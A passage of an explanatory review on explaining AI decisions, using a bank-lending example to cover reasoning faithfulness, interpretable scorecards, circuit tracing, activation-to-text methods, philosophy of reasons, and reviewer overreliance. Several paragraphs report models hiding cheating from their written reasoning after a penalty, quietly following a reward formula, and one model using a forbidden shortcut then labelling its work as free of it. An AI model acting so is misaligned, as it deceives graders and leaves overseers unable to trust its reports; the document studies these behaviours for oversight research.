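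Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. Google's approach to the safety of Gemini 4 Argon includes not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The evidence comes from a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for cheating was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, but signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of cheating that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

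In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning it in the other run. The comparison rests on one small run, but the result is unsurprising, because a model can avoid a penalty on certain words by no longer writing them.

Cheah and colleagues rewarded a model for mentioning an influence only when the influence was real, whereas Google's run penalised mentioning it whether or not it was real. A well-meaning lender could make the same mistake by penalising every reference to race in a model's reasoning. The references would probably disappear, but race might still affect the recommendations, and a reviewer could not tell from the text alone whether it did.

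Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Cheng notes that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not yet exist. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had already drawn on 25 interviews with experts to examine how better capabilities might weaken oversight. The institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If a model reaches its recommendation that way, a reviewer can read only what it writes afterwards, unless she can find evidence inside the network.

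## Can the computation itself be read?

The bank could avoid many of these problems by switching to an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. Nobody would then need a second program, or the model's own account, to explain it. If only a large network can do the job, researchers can try to work out what its internal calculations do, though they have only partly succeeded so far.

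### Scorecards, rule lists and additive models

A scorecard gives points for a few facts and converts the total into an estimate of risk. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, shows one that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. The prisoner gets one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for an arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being aged 18 to 24 on release. Being 40 or older subtracts a point.

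| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, gets one point for his record and one for his age, so his predicted risk of arrest is 73.1%. With the same record, it would be 50% at age 30 and 26.9% at 45. The formula is risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), so each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. People have long written scorecards by hand, but a program called RiskSLIM produced this one. It searched for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that fitted past cases well, with a penalty for each fact it used.

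A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that applies decides the case. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A program called CORELS found these rules by making this sum as small as possible:

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

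If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

One rule covers the bank's decisions on all eight kinds of applicant: refuse if income is low and credit use is high, and otherwise approve. The rule makes it obvious that a short credit history never changes the decision. The applicant could not have learned this from an attribution that gave his short history 5 points.

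An additive model replaces the fixed points with curves:

score = base + f₁(income) + f₂(credit use) + f₃(length of history)

A reader finds an applicant's score by taking one value from each curve and adding them up. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) discusses the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model developed at Microsoft Research. It describes the resulting explanations of single predictions as exact, since the values being added are the calculation itself. Additive models can also include terms for pairs of features, so the loan formula is a small additive model.

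Some of these models are easier to read than others. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that a person can work through as a whole, such as small decision trees, from those they can understand one part at a time, such as explainable boosting machines (EBMs). A loan officer could memorise three rules, but with an EBM's 60 curves she could only check that the values read from them were added correctly.

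### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that institutions making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if a company keeps it secret. A simplified explanation cannot match the model on every input, and Rudin adds that if one did, it could replace the black box.

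The bank could check whether the explanation and the model agree about a particular applicant, but a second model can match the first one's outputs while using different features. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only things correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

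She also thinks black boxes are hard to use well. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects many do not know this. It also requires more than 130 entries per form, so if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. The three rules above use only age, sex and prior offences, and they were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County in Florida. Rudin suggests that courts keep buying such tools partly because no company could make money selling three rules.

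Her point about faithfulness is stronger against attributions than against counterfactuals, since both of the applicant's letters were true of the model. She objects to counterfactuals because, as those letters illustrated, the smallest change differs from person to person and may depend on facts the model does not have.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The weaker proposal is easier to defend because the accuracy lost by giving up a black box may differ from case to case, and institutions would have to measure it.

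### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful features, such as credit files. She argues that when data are limited, many models are usually about equally accurate, even if they disagree about individual people, and that with so many models, at least one is probably simple. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

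Reading a model can improve its accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data differed by at most 1%. But interpreting the results exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

Later comparisons often use AUC. For a credit model, this is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports an average AUC over 40 datasets of 0.9188 for EBMs, 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost, the last two being widely used boosting ensembles. The EBMs' lead came from the 16 synthetic datasets, and the three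 were almost level on the 24 real ones. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM scored 0.8430 and the best black box 0.8440.

There is also evidence that a readable model can be less accurate. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model. Of every 1,000 pairs of people with different outcomes, the black box would put about 83 in the wrong order and the additive model about 100. The paper defends keeping the black box and explaining it, because predictions built from the explanations came close to those of the black box. That may be enough for someone who wants to understand the model's general behaviour, but explanations that fit well on average can still be wrong for a particular applicant.

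Additive models can lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many features, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out. They also have stronger competitors than in 2018. *TabAbax* (2026) reports October 2026 results from BeyondArena, which ranks 41 methods on 142 datasets. Large pre-trained models lead, LightGBM comes 19th and XGBoost 25th, and linear models are at or near the bottom. EBMs are not ranked, but if they only match boosting ensembles, they are probably well behind the leaders too.

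A model can still rank high by winning often by small margins. In the cardiovascular study, one of the black boxes, a pre-trained model called TabICL, beat the EBM by only 0.001. TabICL took more than 19 minutes of computing to score 88,413 people, while the EBM took a tenth of a second.

The bank therefore has to compare models on its own data, and it should try several readable ones. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and a method that searches for short formulas usually did best at predicting a quantity. No method was consistently ahead at sorting cases into two classes, such as default and repayment, and the properties of a dataset did not predict which method would do best.

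### When the input is a picture or a text

Scorecards need facts that mean something individually, such as "low income". The brightness of one pixel doesn't mean anything by itself, nor does the presence of the word "not" in a letter. Large networks are useful for images and text largely because they find meaningful patterns by themselves, but that part of their calculation is hard to read.

Partial alternatives exist for images. Rudin describes a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures. It identifies a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows, and its output is a weighted sum of these similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later statement of her position,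 extends this claim to the most challenging image benchmarks. However, the network also learns how to measure similarity, so a reader can see which two heads it matched but not necessarily why it rated them as similar.

No scorecard can replace a language model that reads an applicant's letters and writes a recommendation. The bank could instead have the model extract the applicant's income and debts from the letters, and then use a scorecard to make the decision. The extraction would still be opaque, but a clerk could check each figure against the letters. This works only if everything relevant to the decision can be reduced to a few such facts.

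### A readable rule can still be unjustified

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a scorecard for predicting which prisoners would violate parole. According to Rudin, the scorecard raised people's predicted risk if they were a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Any official could follow the calculation, and a prisoner who saw it would have known why his score was high. But being able to follow the calculation would not have made it fair to keep someone in prison for being an immigrant.

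The CORELS rules raise a similar problem. They predict an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those who have never been arrested. Even if this prediction is accurate for the group, a judge would need a further argument for detaining a particular 19-year-old because of his age and sex. The arrests that the rules predict also depend on where the police patrol, as well as on who commits crimes.

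A readable rule lets the young man object to the use of age and sex without first proving that the model used them. With a black box, he would need evidence that it did, which attributions and counterfactuals often fail to provide.

### Tracing an answer through a network

Researchers who study a network's internal computation start from its activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes a text. A single unit usually responds to many unrelated things, so labelling the units one by one does not work. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Anthropic developed to avoid this problem.

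Researchers first train a second network to reproduce the results of many of the model's internal calculations. This network has many units, but only a few can be active at once, which tends to make each unit respond to a single recognisable thing. The units are called features, although they are internal to the network, unlike an input such as income. Researchers label each internal feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. For a given prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later ones and to the output. They remove the weak connections and draw the rest as a diagram called an attribution graph.

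The graph describes the second network, so researchers have to check it against the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

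They also asked the model for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. The graph showed two calculations running side by side. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. But when they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

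The researchers explain the mismatch by how the model learned. It learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, and separately developed its way of adding as training adjusted its weights to make its answers more accurate. The self-explanation is a good justification, since the schoolbook method proves that the sum is 95, but it is false as a report of what caused the answer. The tests of self-explanations in the previous section could only change a model's input or text and observe the result. Here, the researchers could compare the explanation with evidence of the calculation itself.

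In an example closer to a real decision, Lindsey and colleagues invented a patient with textbook symptoms, a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache. They asked the model which other symptom a doctor should check for, and it suggested visual disturbances. Its internal features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active, although the prompt did not mention the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. In another invented case, a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the graph was less clear, and the researchers could not tell whether the model had compared one diagnosis with another.

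### How much of an output does a trace account for?

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the second network's reconstruction of the internal calculations had an error of 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced a much smaller research model's internal calculations with the second network's reconstructions, the most likely next word stayed the same for only half of the test prompts, though they had left out prompts where the model was very confident. Researchers can add the errors back in to make the output match on a particular prompt, but nobody can interpret those errors. Simplifying the graph by removing about nine-tenths of its points also typically reduces the behaviour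 it explains by 20%.

The method also leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a language model selects which earlier words to use. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model chose B because it had internally marked B as the correct answer, but not how it had recognised 1945 as correct. If a language model recommended refusing a loan, the graph might likewise show that the model had used a line about the applicant's debts, but not why it had picked that line out of a long file.

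### Turning internal activity into sentences

People need training to read attribution graphs, so researchers have looked for ways to translate activations into ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. However, a leading question can prompt these models to make a plausible guess.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that needs no question. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and another tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between the original activation h and the recovered activation ĥ. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, the English description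 replaces the compressed code that an autoencoder would normally use.

The recovered activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. This does not prove the sentences are true, because the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as recovery improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on readable summaries written by Claude. They then tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French. Recovery worsened only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

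The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched something that affects the model's behaviour. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. In a similar test, they tried to change the rhyme a model was planning from "rabbit" to "mouse", and succeeded about half the time.

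Many of the sentences are false. For example, a description of a text about Korean history might name a source the text never mentions. Researchers can catch such errors by reading the text, but they can't check a sentence about what the model was inferring or planning in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims that recurred in descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true. They recommend using the sentences to form hypotheses and testing these in other ways.

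Later work has questioned where the sentences come from. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a common objection that the translating model may simply reconstruct the text being processed, which would reveal nothing about how the original model used it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some reconstruction, but their descriptions are too short to reproduce a long text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that some results reflect the translating model's processing instead of the original model's. If so, a description could contain a sensible inference that the original model never made.

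Anthropic has nevertheless used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Mythos Preview once used a programming shortcut that its instructions had forbidden, then labelled its work as free of the shortcut. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but its written output did not.

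These audits can help decide whether to release a model, but they do not explain a decision about a particular person. A bank using the method would also need access to the model's activations, which a company selling a language model as an online service may not provide. The method produces about 500 words or word fragments for each activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to cover every word of a text longer than about 10,000 words.

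Suppose a bank used a second model to translate its lending model's computation on a refused applicant's file into words, and according to the translation, the lending model inferred that he was a recent immigrant. The translating model might have guessed this from his name, and even if the lending model did infer it, that might not have affected its recommendation. The reviewer should change the name in the file, run the lending model several more times, and see whether it still recommends refusing him.

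## Can a model's output have reasons in the human sense?

Suppose the reviewer's tests show the bank exactly which facts in the file caused the refusal. Philosophers disagree about whether any of those causes could also be a reason, in the sense that a loan officer has reasons. They also disagree about whether anyone owes the applicant an explanation.

The 20 points that the loan formula adds for low income combined with high credit use are a good test case. An applicant with those two marks and a long credit history scores 50% and gets no loan, but without the extra points he would score 30% and get it. Suppose the bank's only ground for adding them is that past borrowers with both marks defaulted more often than the separate effects of the marks would predict, and nobody at the bank knows why.

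### Causes without reasons

When a loan officer refuses an applicant because of his debts, she wants the bank to get its money back and sees his debts as a reason not to lend. On one view, nothing in a model corresponds to these attitudes, so its output has causes but no reasons. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) writes that asking an automated system to explain itself is like asking a cloud why it rained on her.

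Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues for this view by considering two families of theories about reasons. Theories in the first family identify a person's reasons with states or dispositions that cause her to act. Graff finds it unclear how such states in a black-box model could amount to regarding something as a point in favour. According to the second family, to give a person's reason is to interpret her act so that it makes sense from her own perspective. The interpreter must then be able to answer further questions about why the person thought that reason mattered, which requires the person to have recognisable concerns and beliefs.

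If the applicant asks why the combination of marks is so bad, the loan officer can usually answer. She might say that someone with a small income and little unused credit can't cover an unexpected bill. The formula contains no further answer of that kind, because 20 is just the number that fitted the records. Graff concludes that the results of explanation methods are better treated as causal explanations, and warns that calling them reasons may lead people to rely on models too much.

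*Making AI Intelligible* points out that we must know exactly what a system's output means before we can ask for a reason for it. That meaning can be unclear. If a model gives a loan applicant a score of 55%, the score might mean that 55 of every 100 people with the same characteristics default, that this applicant has a 55% chance of defaulting, or that the bank should refuse the loan. The correlation between those characteristics and default directly supports only the first claim.

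### Considerations that control the answer

Other philosophers do not require an inner attitude. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) propose that a system's motivating reasons are the pieces of information that play a certain functional role in determining its output, even if the system is not aware of them. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons. They start from the premise that people use these systems because they work so well.

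The functional account seems too generous when applied to the loan formula. If two marks that raise a score are the formula's reasons, a thermostat has a reason to turn on the heating. The account is more attractive for language models, whose output can include considerations and answers to questions about them. If the stated considerations actually control the model's recommendation, a loan officer can use them much as she would use a colleague's. She can check whether they are true and predict what the model will recommend for the next applicant.

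Sarkar (2024) objects that language models' explanations of their output are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the mechanical process that produced it. But a loan officer's reasons do not describe what her neurons did either. The objection is strongest when the stated considerations made no difference to the output, and researchers can test whether they did.

Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan and explains that someone with both marks can't cover an unexpected bill. The officer could test whether the combination matters by removing one mark from the file. To test whether the recommendation depends on the applicant's ability to cover a bill, she would have to add something like a large savings account. Even if that changed the recommendation, she would still need separate evidence that people without savings default more often.

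Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* applies a more demanding standard, from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Like the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, Brandom holds that people commit themselves when they give a reason. He adds that when their claims are incompatible, they are bound afterwards by how they repair or withdraw them. If the officer points out that the model recommended approving a similar applicant yesterday, the model may apologise and revise its answer. But unless someone stores the correction or retrains the model, the apology will not affect tomorrow's files. The stated considerations may therefore be enough for the officer to check one file, but the applicant could hold only the bank to them, not the model.

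### The reasons of the people who set the policy

People at the bank had reasons for choosing to predict default, for picking the training records, and for setting the limit at 30%. Taylor allows that an automated system may have reasons "by proxy", meaning those of the company that uses it, although companies often keep these secret. Gillis and Simons, in *Explanation < Justification*, argue that justification should guide the governance of algorithmic decisions, and that the right form of explanation depends on who is justifying what to whom. If the reasons belong to the people who set the policy, those people must justify the policy, but not each output.

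This lets people criticise choices that no account of a single output would reveal. Huang and Grote give examples in which developers predicted the wrong thing, such as the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their medical needs. A lender makes a similar choice when it decides whether a payment three months late counts as a default.

It also clarifies what the bank must say about the 20 points. The correlation is a good reason to expect defaults among people like the past borrowers, but how far the bank should rely on it in setting policy depends on why it holds. If people with both marks default because they can't cover unexpected bills, the pattern will probably last. If most of them worked at one factory that closed, it may already have ended. If the bank charged these borrowers unusually high interest, it helped cause the defaults and could perhaps prevent some by charging less.

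The bank can use the correlation responsibly without knowing the mechanism. The philosopher Alex London, whose work Taylor discusses, points out that doctors have strong evidence for many treatments whose effects they cannot explain well. But the bank would have to keep testing the pattern. Once it refuses everyone with both marks, it stops learning whether such people would repay, so it might need to lend to a few of them anyway.

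A sound policy can give the wrong result for a particular person. Suppose the applicant's credit use is high only because he paid a hospital bill that his insurer will refund next week. The bank defends its rule to him in the same way as to everyone else with the two marks, so its defence does not address his situation. According to Huang and Grote, Dishaw (2025) holds that the justification of an algorithmic decision must give the reasons for that particular decision.

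The bank can combine the two by defending the rule, confirming that both marks are true of the applicant, and having someone check whether his circumstances defeat the rule's purpose. This is practical with the five-number formula. With a large network, people chose the target, the data and the limit, but nobody chose to add 20 points for the combination of marks, and perhaps nobody knows that the network does something similar. Their main reason for relying on any output is that the network predicts well overall, and that reason is the same whether it approves or refuses an applicant.

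### Supplying a person with reasons

A model might also help a person form their own reasons. Baum and colleagues want systems to give reasons for their recommendations so that the person who decides can be morally responsible for the decision. In their example, a manager called Herbert makes the final hiring decisions. A hidden bias leads an accredited system, which he justifiably trusts, to recommend rejecting April, a Black applicant. If Herbert follows the recommendation, he can't know that he is discriminating against her, so Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not morally responsible for the discrimination. If the system had cited her college, hobbies and postcode, he might have become suspicious.

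In a second version, Herbert had already placed April among his top three candidates, and the system leaves her out. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs, even though each qualification alone counts in her favour. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, so it would be arbitrary either to follow the system or to overrule it. Baum and colleagues therefore argue that unexplained recommendations are pointless when the user already agrees with them, and unusable when he disagrees and his own reasons are inconclusive. They concede that a track record can sometimes settle the matter. This concession matters much more for lending than for hiring, where it is harder to establish whether anyone picked the best candidate.

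Baum and colleagues want an explanation to show whether the person and the system disagree about the facts or about how the facts bear on the decision. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The bribe might cancel the value of her Yale degree, or it might itself count against her as a sign of poor character. A counterfactual such as "the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed Yale" does not show which role the bribe played, and Herbert may accept one and reject the other.

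In the loan case, an officer who treated the two marks separately would estimate a 30% chance of default and approve the loan. "The combination adds 20 points" shows her where her estimate differs from the model's, but not which estimate is right. To judge that, she needs evidence, for example that 500 of 1,000 past borrowers with both marks and a long history defaulted, when the separate effects would predict 300. If this convinces her, it becomes her own reason. A system could therefore give people reasons even if Graff is right that it has none.

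Such an account is harder to get from a large network. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the network may contain no reasoning process, that researchers may be unable to find one, or that people may be unable to understand it. They suggest attributing reasons to a simpler approximation of the network, like the ones LIME produces. But they also require an explanation to cite information that actually contributed to the recommendation, and an approximation may cite information that didn't, as in the dispute over COMPAS and race. Herbert could still weigh the considerations an approximation gave him, but he could not rely on them to discover whether the original system had discriminated against April.

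### Is there a moral right to an explanation?

Whatever the law requires, the bank may have a moral duty to explain itself. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) gives an influential argument that institutions often have such a duty. On the theory of rights she uses, a right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, and must do so better than the alternatives would and without imposing too great a burden. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes being able to influence an institution's rules, plan one's behaviour around them, and get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected.

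Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of these things, because he never learns the charge against him or how the court works. Vredenburgh compares him to teachers in Washington, D.C., who were fired on the basis of a model's evaluations and could find nobody to explain why. She applies the right only to hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, including private ones that control important goods.

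Vredenburgh wants institutions to state their rules and the main reasons for them, and to tell people what generally causes the outcomes that the rules reward, such as repaying a loan. She does not usually require an account of the decision-maker's motives. One of her examples is an Australian system that looked for welfare fraud by assuming that people earned their income evenly over the year, and so wrongly sent debt notices to many people with seasonal or insecure work. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without knowing exactly how the system had handled their cases.

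A simple explanation may leave out what a person needs, but a bank can't afford to study every applicant's life and write a personal one. Vredenburgh would require institutions to describe their rules in general terms and give people free access to experts, like the caseworkers who help people deal with welfare offices. When the stakes are high and an institution is distributing harms or entitlements, she would prohibit procedures so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to comply. She is also confident that explanation techniques for complex models are cheap and available. The disagreements between attribution methods make this doubtful for large networks, though not for the loan formula.

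Taylor makes three objections. First, complex systems may not yield reliable information about what made a difference to a decision. Second, people sometimes need reasons, which a machine does not have. Third, a right to explanation would subject banks, hospitals and schools to far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers faced, which raises the double-standard question again.

Taylor's objection about reasons is less damaging to Vredenburgh than it seems, because Vredenburgh asks the institution for reasons. In Taylor's own example, a mortgage applicant learns that her lack of a long loan history counted against her. A long history might matter because it indicates responsible borrowing, or only because affluent people tend to have one, which would arguably be less fair. The bank could investigate which explanation is right, and could do the same for the 20 points. If it keeps its reasons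 secret, that is an argument for making it disclose them.

Taylor would instead judge automated systems by their outcomes, for example whether they consistently favour the rich. An audit of outcomes could reveal such a pattern even if nobody could explain the model. The loan applicant would not learn from it that a clerk had dropped a digit from his income. Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect individual autonomy.

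Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, consider explanations of particular bureaucratic decisions, explanations that give the public reasons citizens owe one another, and general explanations of whole systems. They argue that a right to any of these is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it. The example of the mistyped income supports this argument, since the bank could show the applicant his file without explaining anything. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to justify a right. Rarity alone does not seem decisive, because a right of appeal is also valuable mainly in the minority of cases that went wrong, and much depends on how expensive the explanations are to provide.

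People may also be unable to use these explanations. As Huang and Grote report, Grote and Paulo (2025) argue that interpreting explanations of algorithms correctly takes statistical literacy and specialist knowledge that most people lack. Vredenburgh's free experts are a good answer, but they change what the right provides, because an applicant who can't assess the evidence for the 20 points mainly needs an independent person to assess it.

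Cordasco and Véliz argue that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to an explanation, even in principle. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and can be checked independently. They say these requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers, whether people or machines, have to discover the right criteria as they go. Choosing a chief executive is probably like this. A lender that fixes a short list of criteria in advance largely avoids the conflict, but one that lets a network find its own patterns may not. Cordasco and Véliz still think that legality, fairness and trust sometimes require a detailed explanation.

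Others give the right to an explanation a different basis. *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (Kim and Routledge 2021) bases it on trust. Lazar (2024) is concerned with political power. In an earlier version of his argument, as Taylor describes it, the people who authorise the use of power must be able to determine that it is legitimate and properly authorised, and they need explanations to do so. Huang and Grote report that Lazar would add such considerations to self-advocacy, while Dishaw (2025) and Grant and colleagues (2025) think the right needs something more fundamental. Huang and Grote also cite Grant and colleagues for the point that an unreliable model will almost inevitably fail to be fair or legitimate. The applicant could then complain about an unreliable model even if no explanation would have helped him get a loan.

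The choice of foundation affects who should receive the explanation and what it should contain. If the purpose is public control of power, the bank might satisfy it by publishing its rule, its evidence for the 20 points and its reasons for the 30% limit. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2025) argues that the people affected need justifications as well as descriptions of how a system works. If Dishaw is right that justifications must concern the particular decision, the applicant with the hospital bill could read everything the bank published and still not have a justification for the decision about him.

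## Do explanations help the person who must check a recommendation?

The applicant with the hospital bill needs somebody at the bank to notice that the model's recommendation doesn't suit his case. Banks and public bodies often give this job to a reviewer, such as a loan officer, who sees the recommendation and makes the final decision. Many researchers have hoped that explanations would help the reviewer accept good recommendations and reject bad ones.

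### Agreeing with the model is not the same as checking it

A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong recommendation, which is called overreliance, or by rejecting a right one, which is called underreliance. Suppose four loan officers each review the same 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. They can only approve or refuse each loan, so an officer who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision. The numbers in the table are invented.

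| Officer | Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | Agreement with the model | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 |
| Ben | 76 | 14 | 90% | 82 |
| Carla | 72 | 4 | 76% | 88 |
| Dev | 60 | 16 | 76% | 64 |

Ann agrees with the model most often but does not improve on its recommendations. Carla and Dev agree with it equally often, but most of the recommendations Carla rejects are wrong, while most of those Dev rejects are right. If an explanation persuaded Dev to accept every recommendation, his right decisions would rise from 64 to 80, even though he would have stopped checking.

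In many early studies that seemed to favour explanations, the AI may have been more accurate alone than when it was helping a person. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists studies in which explanations made people more accurate, but the AI alone would have done better. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%.

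It is also hard to say what counts as a wrong recommendation when the outcome is uncertain. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two identical loan applications that the AI recommends approving. One borrower repays and the other defaults. On the usual definition, an officer who approves both has relied on the AI appropriately in the first case and too much in the second, though she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge her strategy, which is sound if, given what she can know, she follows the AI when it is more likely than she is to be right and her own judgment otherwise. Most experiments avoid this problem by using tasks with known answers.

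### Seeing how the model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a reviewer notices a model's mistakes more easily if she can read the model. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a simple formula that added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts about the apartment or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions.

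People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. This was true even for ordinary apartments, where participants would on average have done better to accept the model's price than to adjust it.

One of the last apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American median, had the same result. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made a difference. In the fourth, seeing the formula again made people correct the mistake less, unless they also saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. The researchers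 suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment.

Yet the formula contained enough information to predict the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her team used its large weight on bathrooms to choose apartments that the model would get wrong. A readable model may therefore be more useful to an analyst who studies it in advance than to a reviewer looking at one file. But the participants were members of the public who saw a couple of dozen apartments at most. Loan officers who used the same scorecard every day might learn its weak points.

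### Explanations, confidence scores and placebos

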